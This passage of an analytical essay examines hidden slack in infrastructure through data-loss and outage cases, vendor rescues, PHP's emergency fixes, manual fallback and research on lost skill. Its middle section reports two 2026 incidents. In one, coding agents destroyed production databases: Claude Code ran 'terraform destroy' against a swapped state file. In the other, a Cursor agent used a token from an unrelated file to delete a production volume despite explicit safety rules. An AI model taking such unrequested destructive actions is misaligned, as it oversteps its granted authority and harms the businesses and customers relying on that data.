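GitLab.com, a website where programmers store and discuss code, nearly lost a day of data because an engineer emptied the wrong database. The site ran on one main database and one standby. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), heavy traffic broke the link between the two that evening. Engineers emptied the standby to rebuild it, but the rebuild stalled. At about 23:30, one of them tried to empty it again and ran the command on the main database by mistake. The engineer stopped the command after a second or two, when only about 4.5 of 300 gigabytes remained.

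Both databases were now useless, and so were the official backups. The nightly backup program was too old for the database, so it had been stopping with an error, and its storage folder was empty. It sent warnings by email, but the receiving mail server rejected them. Engineers had not turned on disk snapshots for the database servers because they thought the other backups were sufficient. Nobody was responsible for testing restores. In the model's terms, the company believed *f* was small, but for the nightly backup it was 1.

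The remaining data was in the staging environment, a version of the site for testing changes. An automatic job copied the main database there once a day, and its last copy was almost 24 hours old. But an engineer testing ways to share the database's workload had wanted fresher data and, according to GitLab's first incident report, "happened to run one manually" about six hours before the deletion. The staging copy was therefore planned, though for another purpose, and only its freshness was accidental. The company still lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. GitLab stored the code separately, and engineers used it to recreate the lost projects in a basic form.

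### The South Korean data center fire

On September 26, 2025, a fire broke out at the Daejeon center of the National Information Resources Service, which runs computers for the South Korean government. Workers were moving lithium-ion batteries out of a server room to reduce the risk of fire. *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a review by South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, reports that the fire gutted the room and that all 709 systems at the center stopped. Five months earlier, an official had refused a fire inspection because the server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

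The fire destroyed 96 South Korean government systems, 95 of which had backups, according to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*. The exception was G-Drive, which stored 858 terabytes of officials' working files online and reportedly had no backup because it was too large. About 125,000 officials used it, and GovTech reports that the interior ministry had recently told staff to keep everything there rather than on their work computers.

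That instruction probably made the loss much worse. Each official's computer would have held only a small part of the files, but thousands of computers in other buildings would together have kept many of them safe from the fire. Centralizing the files removed this hidden slack, and no official copy replaced it. A source in one department said eight years of work had disappeared.

Recovery was slow for the other systems even with backups. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reported that none of the 96 had server disaster recovery, a standby system at another site that can take over. Staff had to restore data by hand and wait for new equipment. They restored 693 of the 709 systems in Daejeon by November 14 and moved the other 16 to a center in Daegu, finishing on December 30, 95 days after the fire. The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government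 to Overhaul Infrastructure* still described G-Drive as lost without backup, so the restoration of the systems does not mean that officials got all their files back.

State auditors later found that the center had set no target times for recovery. According to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), 12 of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to restore. An estimate commissioned by the auditors put the total damage at 351.1 billion won, about six times the center's own lowest figure. The National AI Strategy Committee's task force has proposed that a center in Gongju specialize in backups and serve as a last resort, which would deliberately add the slack that was missing.

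### The deleted television season

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. According to *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026), the program director of the broadcaster, TV4, blamed a human factor and a failed backup, and denied that an agent had acted independently. Landymore pointed out that this denial did not rule out that AI was involved.

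Five days later, Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement. TV4 is not a neutral party, but the only evidence that an agent was involved is what unnamed sources told one newspaper. The case should not count as an AI incident unless better evidence appears.

No copy of the finished edit turned up. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, and TV4 moved the premiere from November to 2027. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, put the loss at many hundreds of days of work. Raw material gives less protection than a copy, but it can make a loss temporary. Some infrastructure data, such as a hospital's heart traces from the previous night, cannot be recreated this way.

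### What leftover copies cost

Leftover copies are often out of date or incomplete. GitLab's staging copy lacked webhooks, the settings that notify other systems when something happens on the site. Engineers had removed them so that tests wouldn't send real notifications, and had to recover them from the original snapshot in a separate step. The staging disks were also cheap and slow, so copying the data back took around 18 hours. A bank that restored a payment ledger from a six-hour-old copy would face a harder problem, because it would need to reconcile the missing payments with other banks' records before it could trust the balances.

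A forgotten copy is also easier to steal, since nobody is watching it. 서울신문's *퇴사자가 하드 뜯어가도 몰랐다… 우주·항공 기술 유출될 판* (2026) describes an audit of South Korean research institutes, some of which work on space technology. Auditors could not determine what had happened to some hard drives used by former staff. They also found that one employee had taken out about 60,000 files from security-sensitive projects and had not deleted them. The drives might have helped recover data after a fire, but a thief could also have used them to get the research.

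Keeping old copies can conflict with a duty to delete. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives people the right in some circumstances to have their personal data erased. A company that erases a customer's record from its live database but forgets an old export still holds the data, and will bring the record back if it later restores the database from that export.

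These costs give organizations good reasons to clear out leftovers, and AI agents could make the work much cheaper. An agent told to free disk space would look for large files that nobody has opened for months, and a leftover backup fits that description. An agent could also add slack by taking a fresh copy before each risky change, as GitLab's engineer did for a different reason. Such a copy would help less if the agent could delete it with its own credentials. None of this section's four cases reliably shows what agents do with old copies, so both effects are inferences from how the copies survived or disappeared.

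## Help from vendors beyond the contract

A vendor's own copies can survive a command that erases everything a customer controls, but the customer cannot restore data from them. Someone at the vendor has to look for the copy, agree to use it and restore the data. In each of two incidents in early 2026, an AI agent deleted a small company's live database and every recent backup the company could see, and staff at the hosting company recovered the data.

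### DataTalks.Club

DataTalks.Club runs online courses in data engineering. Its course platform ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. The owner, Alexey Grigorev, published a timeline of the database's loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post in the newsletter alexeyondata.

In February 2026, Grigorev was moving a second website to AWS using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He already managed the course platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Claude advised him to keep the two projects separate. He combined them anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, so a mistake on the new site could also affect the course platform.

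Terraform uses a state file to keep track of the resources it manages. Grigorev had changed computers and left this file on the old one. At about 10 p.m. on Thursday, February 26, he let the agent run Terraform without it. Terraform had no record of the existing servers, so it started building everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, asked why there were so many and cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

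Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. He didn't notice. The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file, because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting resources one at a time. The command removed the production database, the private network around it and the servers that ran the site.

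Grigorev could have stopped this command as he had stopped the first one. He let it run because it sounded right that Terraform should remove the duplicates it had made. He was in effect making a primed check, and he lacked the one fact that would have shown him the mistake.

AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m. The AWS event log still showed the latest one, but Grigorev could not open it. Around midnight he opened a support ticket and wrote to someone he knew at AWS, who did not answer. He then bought a support plan that promised a response within an hour for production emergencies, which added about 10 percent to his bill. Staff replied in about 40 minutes. They confirmed that the deletion request had covered the snapshots as well as the database, but they found a snapshot on their side that he couldn't see. The engineer on the call tried to restore it but had to pass the job to an internal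 team.

The database came back about 24 hours after the deletion, with 1,943,200 rows in its table of answers. Grigorev had been planning how to rescue the course in progress without it. He wrote that the loss would have been permanent for older courses.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion of its production data in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Writing on Saturday, April 25, 2026, he said the deletion had happened the previous afternoon. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives Friday, April 24, though some reports give April 25.

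The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the company's staging environment, it found a credential that didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at the hosting company Railway. It needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program issue commands, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it could also delete any volume in the account. The volume held production data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

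Crane had given the agent explicit safety rules, and nobody had asked it to delete anything. When he demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own actions is weak evidence of what caused them, but such a guess would fit the events.

Crane blamed Railway for issuing tokens with unlimited permissions. Giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed, but Railway's process for creating tokens did not make it obvious which to choose. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately.

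The volume's backups disappeared from view with it. Crane quoted Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. Within ten minutes of the deletion, he appealed publicly on X to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

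Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduced a message from Monday, April 27, in which he announced that Railway had recovered the data. According to Abdelwahab, the API had only made the backups look unavailable. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case hardware fails or it loses a data center, whether or not the customer has set up any backups. Abdelwahab implies that the data was recovered from these but does not say so outright.

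### How much of the help was goodwill

Neither owner mentions a promise to restore data deleted with the customer's own credentials. Grigorev's new support plan entitled him to a quick reply, but that reply could have been that no data was left. Railway delivered more than it promised in the line Crane quoted from its documentation, and Crane complained that the company had published no commitment on recovery.

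Still, goodwill explains only part of either rescue. Grigorev was paying for the staff time that found his snapshot. Railway's policy was to keep disaster backups, and it had strong commercial reasons to search them for PocketOS. Railway's own API had skipped the usual 48-hour delay, Crane's post was spreading on X and the forum Hacker News, and he had contacted lawyers. Railway might have done the same for a customer who only wrote privately to the support desk, but this case is not evidence of that.

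Both copies were hidden slack to the customers. Grigorev had to consider that his data might be gone for good, and Crane had already started using the three-month-old backup. To Railway, the disaster backups were designed slack, though intended for broken hardware rather than a mistaken command. Grigorev does not explain why AWS still had a snapshot after carrying out a request to delete everything.

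Other Railway customers had less luck. Earlier, on the company's support forum, a customer posting as askara, whose database had reverted to a six-day-old copy, asked whether Railway had a more recent internal backup. The reply was that Railway had no "user accessible backups to restore".

After the PocketOS rescue, a customer who ran a children's science education business and had accidentally deleted a production database's tables asked for similar help. In docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer cites Abdelwahab's post and asks for a check of the disaster backups, since the dashboard had none. An unnamed respondent, who may not have worked for Railway, answered that the cases were very different because PocketOS had lost a whole volume, while this customer's volume was intact and only its contents had changed. Railway could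 not undo individual database commands.

That answer is incomplete, because the customer had not asked Railway to undo a command. An offsite copy made the day before would presumably still have held the tables. Perhaps Railway had no suitable copy or did not open disaster backups for losses of this kind. The customer accepted the explanation and tried to rebuild the data from the database's log files. The publicized rescue of PocketOS had led the customer to expect help that was not available, and the customer remarked that the post about it had arguably given the impression that Railway protected against more than it did.

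The forum threads show that vendors sometimes cannot or will not help. Vendors did help in both agent incidents, but those incidents are well known because their owners wrote about them at length, so they can't be used to estimate how often vendors help.

### Why the help may not scale

Rescuing one customer can take a lot of skilled work. Grigorev's case needed a support engineer on the phone for 40 to 60 minutes and then an internal team for most of a day. PocketOS waited about three days. In another Railway thread, mycal2's *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, a staff member promised to re-escalate a failed restore, and four days later the customer was still asking for news. Staff eventually found that the data had disappeared before the oldest backup, so every backup was a copy of an empty database. They recovered the data another way.

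Suppose a vendor's support team can restore 20 customers a day. If an agent's mistakes bring in 5 requests, the team finishes the same day with time to spare. If a faulty update to a popular agent brings in 2,000 requests at once, the team needs 2,000 ÷ 20 = 100 days, and the average customer waits about 50. In general, if a team can restore *c* customers a day and *N* customers ask at once, the share it restores within *D* days is

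share restored in time = c × D ÷ N, up to a maximum of 1

The table assumes that a customer can survive for three days without its data.

| Requests at once | Days until the team finishes | Share restored within three days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 100% |
| 20 | 1 | 100% |
| 200 | 10 | 30% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 3% |

Absorption falls from 100 percent to 3 percent across the rows, even though the team's skill and willingness stay the same. To restore all 2,000 customers within three days, the team would have to work 33 times as fast. The copies may also expire while customers wait. If the vendor normally deletes internal copies after 30 days, the team will have reached 600 customers by then, and the other 1,400 will lose their data unless somebody suspends the deletions.

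After the Daejeon fire, staff restored government systems at a similar pace, about 14 a day over the first seven weeks.

The main objection to the example is that staff may not have to treat each case separately. If one fault damaged 2,000 databases in the same way, engineers could write a program to restore them all, and the last customer might wait days instead of months. Self-service tools avoid the queue. Railway's documentation, for instance, describes a feature that lets customers who have set it up restore their own databases to a past moment they choose. Discretionary help is most likely to run short when the losses are varied and hard to repair, as they were in the Railway cases. One customer had lost a volume, another had dropped tables, and a third had empty backups.

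Vendors' attention is limited too. Crane's appeal reached a chief executive within minutes, but if 2,000 founders had posted similar appeals that afternoon, most would have gone unread. Paying for priority also works only while few people do it. If every victim had bought the plan Grigorev bought, none would have had priority over the others.

Each of these agent incidents hit one small company, so any claim about a mass deletion, or about power, health or transport, is an inference. Large operators can negotiate contracts with fixed response times, which should make them less dependent on goodwill than PocketOS was. But hospitals that buy their records system from the same supplier also share its specialists, and there may be too few to meet every contract's response time if all the hospitals call on the same day.

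### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Users of open-source software rely even more on outside help, because most have no contract with the people who maintain it. The research firm W3Techs found PHP, a free programming language that runs on web servers, on 69.3 percent of the websites whose server language it could identify, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). On October 21, 2026, PHP's security team released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. AI tools helped to reveal how serious the flaws were, but no AI agent caused the emergency.

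Both flaws involve how PHP handles memory after an error. In one, a request reaches the memory limit while PHP is preparing data, and PHP later treats the half-prepared data as valid. In the other, a fatal error leaves PHP pointing to memory that belonged to an earlier request.

A developer found the first signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024, while fixing something else. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as requiring changes to third-party extensions. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts that the security team, which made decisions by consensus, could not choose a fix and repeatedly stopped and restarted work over several months. The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure". Few developers knew that part of PHP well enough to help, and those who did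 had other duties.

Help became more organized in 2026. In May, the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a second security team and a security grant from Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security. On August 11, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw that day. Staff then worked on the fix full time, and eventually around the clock. The Foundation said this would have been impossible without its funding. Part of the response was therefore designed slack, though most of the companies that depended on it had not paid for it.

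The Foundation had planned to release the fixes on October 22. On October 20, the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online, and Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the Foundation also accused Chainguard, a company with early access to the fix, of publishing it before the release. The security team released the fixes a day early, less than 23 hours after the leak began.

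When PHP's developers correct the program, they publish source code, which has to be compiled before servers can run it. Ondřej Surý, an engineer at the nonprofit Internet Systems Consortium, does this for many Linux users as a volunteer, and has packaged PHP since version 5. His packages let administrators update large numbers of servers without compiling PHP. "If I was not available, it would take more time," he told The Atlantic, adding that some administrators would not have the skills to do it themselves.

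Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution. Although the packages were ready, many operators spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP at all and where to get the fixed version, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the release. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, Whittaker (2026) judged that the response had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. That is hard to establish, because nobody knows how many attacks would have succeeded with a slower response. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

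Restoring a database helps one customer, but one software fix or set of packages can serve millions of servers. For software fixes, *N* in the queue model is therefore the number of separate flaws rather than the number of victims, so maintainers can help an enormous number of users as long as few problems arrive at once.

AI-assisted research is finding more problems. Between July 1 and the October release, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI tools help sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. The team left a third related flaw for a routine release because it depended on a very unlikely combination of settings (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). In November it fixed seven more vulnerabilities,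 all critical, one of which came from an incomplete October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

The fixes also do little for servers that nobody maintains. PHP's developers no longer provide regular updates for versions before 8.2, although they supplied limited source code fixes for three older versions this time. Greig cites the security group Cisco Talos's estimate that roughly half of vulnerable systems may never receive a patch.

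Few people maintain PHP and its packages. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Monitor's *PHP poganja 70 odstotkov spletnih strani, zanj pa skrbi peščica ljudi* (2026), and relies on donations and grants. Surý told The Atlantic that open-source work sometimes feels like exploitation and that "any exploitation is not sustainable", as quoted by Moren (2026) in *The one guy who manages most of PHP distribution is a volunteer*. A company that updates its servers from his packages has no agreement with him, so he could stop tomorrow without owing it notice.

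## Working by hand when automation fails

Organizations can sometimes carry on by hand while they wait for someone to repair a failed system. This leaves time for slower kinds of help, such as a vendor's search for a lost backup.

### What manual work needs

Suppose the computer that runs a town's water pumping station fails. Staff can take over only if the valves have handwheels, because a valve that moves only on an electronic command stays where the computer left it. Someone has to know which valves to open and in what order. Enough people must know this, because two people who can run one station cannot run twelve at once. They also need information that does not come from the failed computer, such as the reading on a tank gauge, to tell whether the tank is about to overflow.

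Losing any one of the four stops the work. If *e*, *k*, *n* and *i* are the chances that the equipment, knowledge, numbers and information are there on the day, and these chances are unrelated, then

chance that manual work succeeds = e × k × n × i

When each of the four factors is at 90 percent, their product is 66 percent. If any factor is zero, so is the product. New handwheels don't help a station where nobody remembers the order of the valves. The formula also overstates the result, because the failure that makes manual work necessary often also cuts off the information needed to do it.

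### Ukraine, December 2015

On December 23, 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. Company staff interviewed for *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said the attacks began within 30 minutes of each other. The attackers used the companies' own remote access and control software to open breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines. One company, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations from about 3:35 p.m., leaving 80,000 customers without power.

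The attackers also tried to slow the repair. They wiped computers in the control rooms and scheduled shutdowns of the servers' backup power. They overwrote the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so even a repaired control room could not have closed the breakers remotely. Thousands of fake calls blocked one company's telephone lines.

After the cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, field staff went to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand, according to SANS, a cybersecurity training organization. Kyivoblenergo had reconnected all its customers by 6:56 p.m., and the three affected companies took between three and six hours to restore power. The breakers still had manual controls, and the companies still had enough people who knew how to use them. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016),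 by SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's center for sharing security information, concludes that losing the control rooms' view of the grid only delayed the recovery.

A local grid can give staff some time to take over by hand when its control system fails. The SANS analyst had seen many control systems fail without a blackout, because power keeps flowing until something changes the state of the network. A process that needs constant adjustment would give staff less time to reach the controls.

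Manual work restored power but not normal operations. When CISA issued its alert two months later, all three companies were still running under constraints. SANS also warned that utilities that rely more on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. The attack did not test this expert judgment, but the Ukrainian case is consistent with it. The companies' automation let an attacker open their breakers remotely, but they still had enough field staff to close them the same evening.

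### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

On March 19, 2019, ransomware locked files on thousands of computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum company with 35,000 employees and 170 plants. Its IT staff shut down the network to stop the attack from spreading. Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, reports that the entire workforce used pen and paper for the first few days. Executives wrote warning signs by hand, photographed them and texted the pictures to plant managers, who had local shops print them.

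Some plants switched to manual procedures, and retired employees who knew the old paper system volunteered to help keep production going. They were hidden slack, because the company's payroll and recovery plans would not normally list them. Briggs wrote for Microsoft, which had helped with the recovery, and does not say how many retirees returned, so it is unclear how much they contributed. Fewer people remember the paper system each year, and employees hired after it ended cannot replace them.

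Hydro said that its bauxite, primary metal, rolled products and energy businesses produced at close to normal levels, though only through laborious manual work. Its Extruded Solutions business, which presses aluminum into shapes, suffered the worst disruption, and several of its plants stopped for a time. One likely reason is that extrusion plants make specific shapes for specific customers, so workers who can run the press by hand still need to know what each customer ordered. At one Norwegian plant, staff searched through paper documents to find out. Hydro estimated the total cost at about 800 million kroner. Briggs gives a lower figure of nearly $71 million.

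### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike caused a much larger failure by accident. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its software. The file made the software read memory outside its permitted range, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines.

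Withdrawing the file did not help computers that crashed again before they could download the correction. For these, CrowdStrike told staff in its *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024) to start the machine in a special recovery mode, find and delete the bad file, and restart. If this simple repair takes 15 minutes per machine, 8.5 million machines need about 2.1 million hours. In a letter to CrowdStrike's chief executive, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2024) cited reports of "millions of manual labor hours" and noted that a shortage of cybersecurity workers made the job harder. The true figure is uncertain, because some machines recovered after a simple restart and others were a long drive away.

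Many companies encrypt their disks with BitLocker, a Windows feature, and staff may need a recovery key to repair an encrypted machine. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that some organizations could not readily get their keys because of the outage itself. On July 20, CrowdStrike published an experimental workaround for machines without an available key.

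Delta's chief executive said the airline had to reset 40,000 servers by hand after the CrowdStrike outage (OPB, *Delta’s CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million*, 2024). At 15 minutes each, that is 10,000 hours of work, or five days of ten-hour shifts for 200 technicians. The outage also disrupted the system that matches pilots and flight attendants with flights. It was the airline's busiest weekend of the summer, and a dispatcher with a telephone can rearrange only a few crews. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights, and Fortune (2024) reported that it expected to lose $380 million in revenue and spend another $170 million on passengers and crews.

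CrowdStrike's customers began repairing machines by hand, and the company introduced automated methods on July 22. *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024), a CrowdStrike executive's statement to Congress, reports that about 99 percent of the company's Windows sensors were back online by July 29. Engineers could therefore speed up the repair of many machines with the same fault, but only after three days. An AI agent might write and test such a repair sooner, as long as neither the agent nor the tools it needs run on the crashed machines.

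AI agents did not cause any of these three failures. If an agent opened a grid's breakers by mistake, crews could presumably close them as the Ukrainian crews did, but only if the company still had crews after handing the work to agents.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, published "Ironies of Automation", a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She described designers who see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. The designers can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so operators keep the rest, which is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

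People are poor at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Taking over is also difficult because something has already gone wrong, and the process may need more skill than usual. Operators also have less skill than before because they have had less practice.

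Bainbridge described how operators get worse at manual control without practice. An experienced operator adjusts a control in a few smooth moves, while one who is out of practice overshoots, overcorrects and can set the whole process swinging. People are slow to recall knowledge they seldom use, and they learn good strategies only by trying them and seeing the results. Operators also need to know what state the plant is in. In plants run by hand, they often came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone called to an emergency has no time for this.

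Bainbridge also saw that the problem would grow with time. The first people to monitor an automated plant have skills from running it themselves, but their successors will never have learned them. She concluded that the most reliable automatic systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, might require the most spending on training. She suggested that operators take control briefly each shift or, where that was impractical, practice on a simulator, though she recognized that a simulator cannot reproduce a fault nobody has imagined.

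Automation can also make takeovers rarer, so her argument does not prove that it makes a plant more dangerous. Suppose a plant needs 100 takeovers a year and operators fail at 2 percent of them, causing two serious failures. If automation cuts the takeovers to ten and operators now fail at 10 percent, there is one serious failure a year and the plant is safer. If they fail at 30 percent, there are three and the plant is more dangerous. In both cases operators handle a smaller share of takeovers successfully than before, so a risk model that still assumes 98 percent is wrong.

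### Measurements of lost skill

The best-known evidence on AI and lost skill comes from a Polish study that Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They studied colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centers introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Endoscopists then did some examinations with it and some without, depending on the date.

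The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

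The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. It remained lower after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. They attributed the drop to doctors getting used to the AI's prompts and becoming less attentive or less motivated when they work without them.

The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, pointed to workload. The table shows that examinations rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three, and hurried doctors may miss more. The last row supports his objection, because detection with AI was also lower than unaided detection had been before. Loss of skill alone would not easily explain that, since the AI was there to help doctors find more, but a heavier workload or a different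 mix of patients could. Three months is also a short time for doctors who have done thousands of procedures to lose a skill. The result justifies a longer trial with a comparison group that never uses AI, but it is weak support for any particular rate of decay.

Pilots provide stronger evidence, because airlines have used autopilots for decades. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator, without the displays that normally guide them. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. The researchers did not assign pilots to the two groups at random, but the finding fits Bainbridge's claim that even experts become less skilled without practice.

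Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested the manual and cognitive skills of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation was available. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display, working out the next navigation step and recognizing failed instruments. Pilots who tended to let their minds wander while the automation flew did worse on such tasks. If the same holds in control rooms, a drill that checks only whether operators can work the valves would miss the larger loss of skill.

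AI can also leave people better at working without it. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of 5,172 customer-support workers. An AI assistant that suggested replies raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15 percent on average, and new workers gained the most. When the assistant unexpectedly went down, workers who had used it still performed better than they had before it was introduced, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. These workers read each suggestion and decided what to send, so they kept practicing the task. An operator who watches an agent do the whole job gets much less practice.

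In a 2026 experiment, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a programming library they did not know. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, which they took without AI, the group with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things scored better than those who let it write the code. One short session cannot show what happens over a career, but it suggests that new staff can finish their work without learning to do it unaided.

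### How a crew loses the ability unseen

A plant can lose its manual fallback through normal turnover even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose a newly automated plant has a crew of ten, all of whom can run it by hand, and that doing so takes at least six of them. Two of these experienced workers leave each year. The company replaces them, but the replacements only ever learn to monitor the automatic system. After *t* years, the number who can run the plant by hand is

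skilled crew = 10 − 2t

The last column of the table shows the chance that at least six skilled people can come when the automation fails, assuming each is available 80 percent of the time.

| End of year | Crew | Can run the plant by hand | Chance that six can come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 97% |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 26% |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 0% |

The plant falls below its minimum crew of six in the third year, when the first departure leaves five people. The usable margin shrinks much earlier. At the end of the second year, the company still has the six people it needs, but because of illness, holidays and unanswered calls, all six will be available only about a quarter of the time. By the end of the third year, planners who go by headcount will calculate a slack of 10 − 6 = 4, but the actual slack is 4 − 6 = −2.

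Normal performance measures wouldn't show this. The crew stays at ten people, and output, downtime and energy use depend on the automation, which is working well. Labor costs may even fall as junior staff replace senior ones. If the company also cut recruitment, managers would at least see the headcount drop.

Teaching one of the two replacements each year would cut the net loss to one person a year and delay the shortage to the fifth year. Teaching both would prevent the shortage, as long as they and the veterans kept in practice. If the veterans' skills faded as the long-haul pilots' apparently did, the shortage would come sooner.

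Liu and colleagues suggest occasionally giving less experienced workers tasks without AI, to find out whether AI is helping them learn or hiding a loss of skill. At this plant, a manual drill in the third year would reveal the shortage if managers chose the crew at random. If they instead had the four remaining veterans direct the crew, the plant might pass and still be unable to run by hand on a night when two of the veterans were away.

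## How pressure for efficiency removes slack

The plant in the last example lost its manual fallback, although nobody decided to give it up. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Jens Rasmussen (1997) argued that organizations lose much of their protection this way, through ordinary decisions that look sensible to the people making them.

### Rasmussen's safety model

Rasmussen described an organization's way of working as a point that moves inside three boundaries. If the point crosses the first, the organization runs out of money; if it crosses the second, staff have more work than they can do; and if it crosses the third, the work is no longer safe and an accident may follow. The point is always moving a little because people vary how they do their jobs from day to day. Rasmussen compared this to the random motion of gas molecules.

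Two steady pressures turn the random motion into a drift. Managers try to cut costs, which moves the operating point away from the boundary of economic failure. Staff try to do the work with less effort, which moves it away from the boundary of unacceptable workload. Both pressures move it toward the boundary of safe operation. Safety campaigns push the other way, but Rasmussen thought they worked only while they continued.

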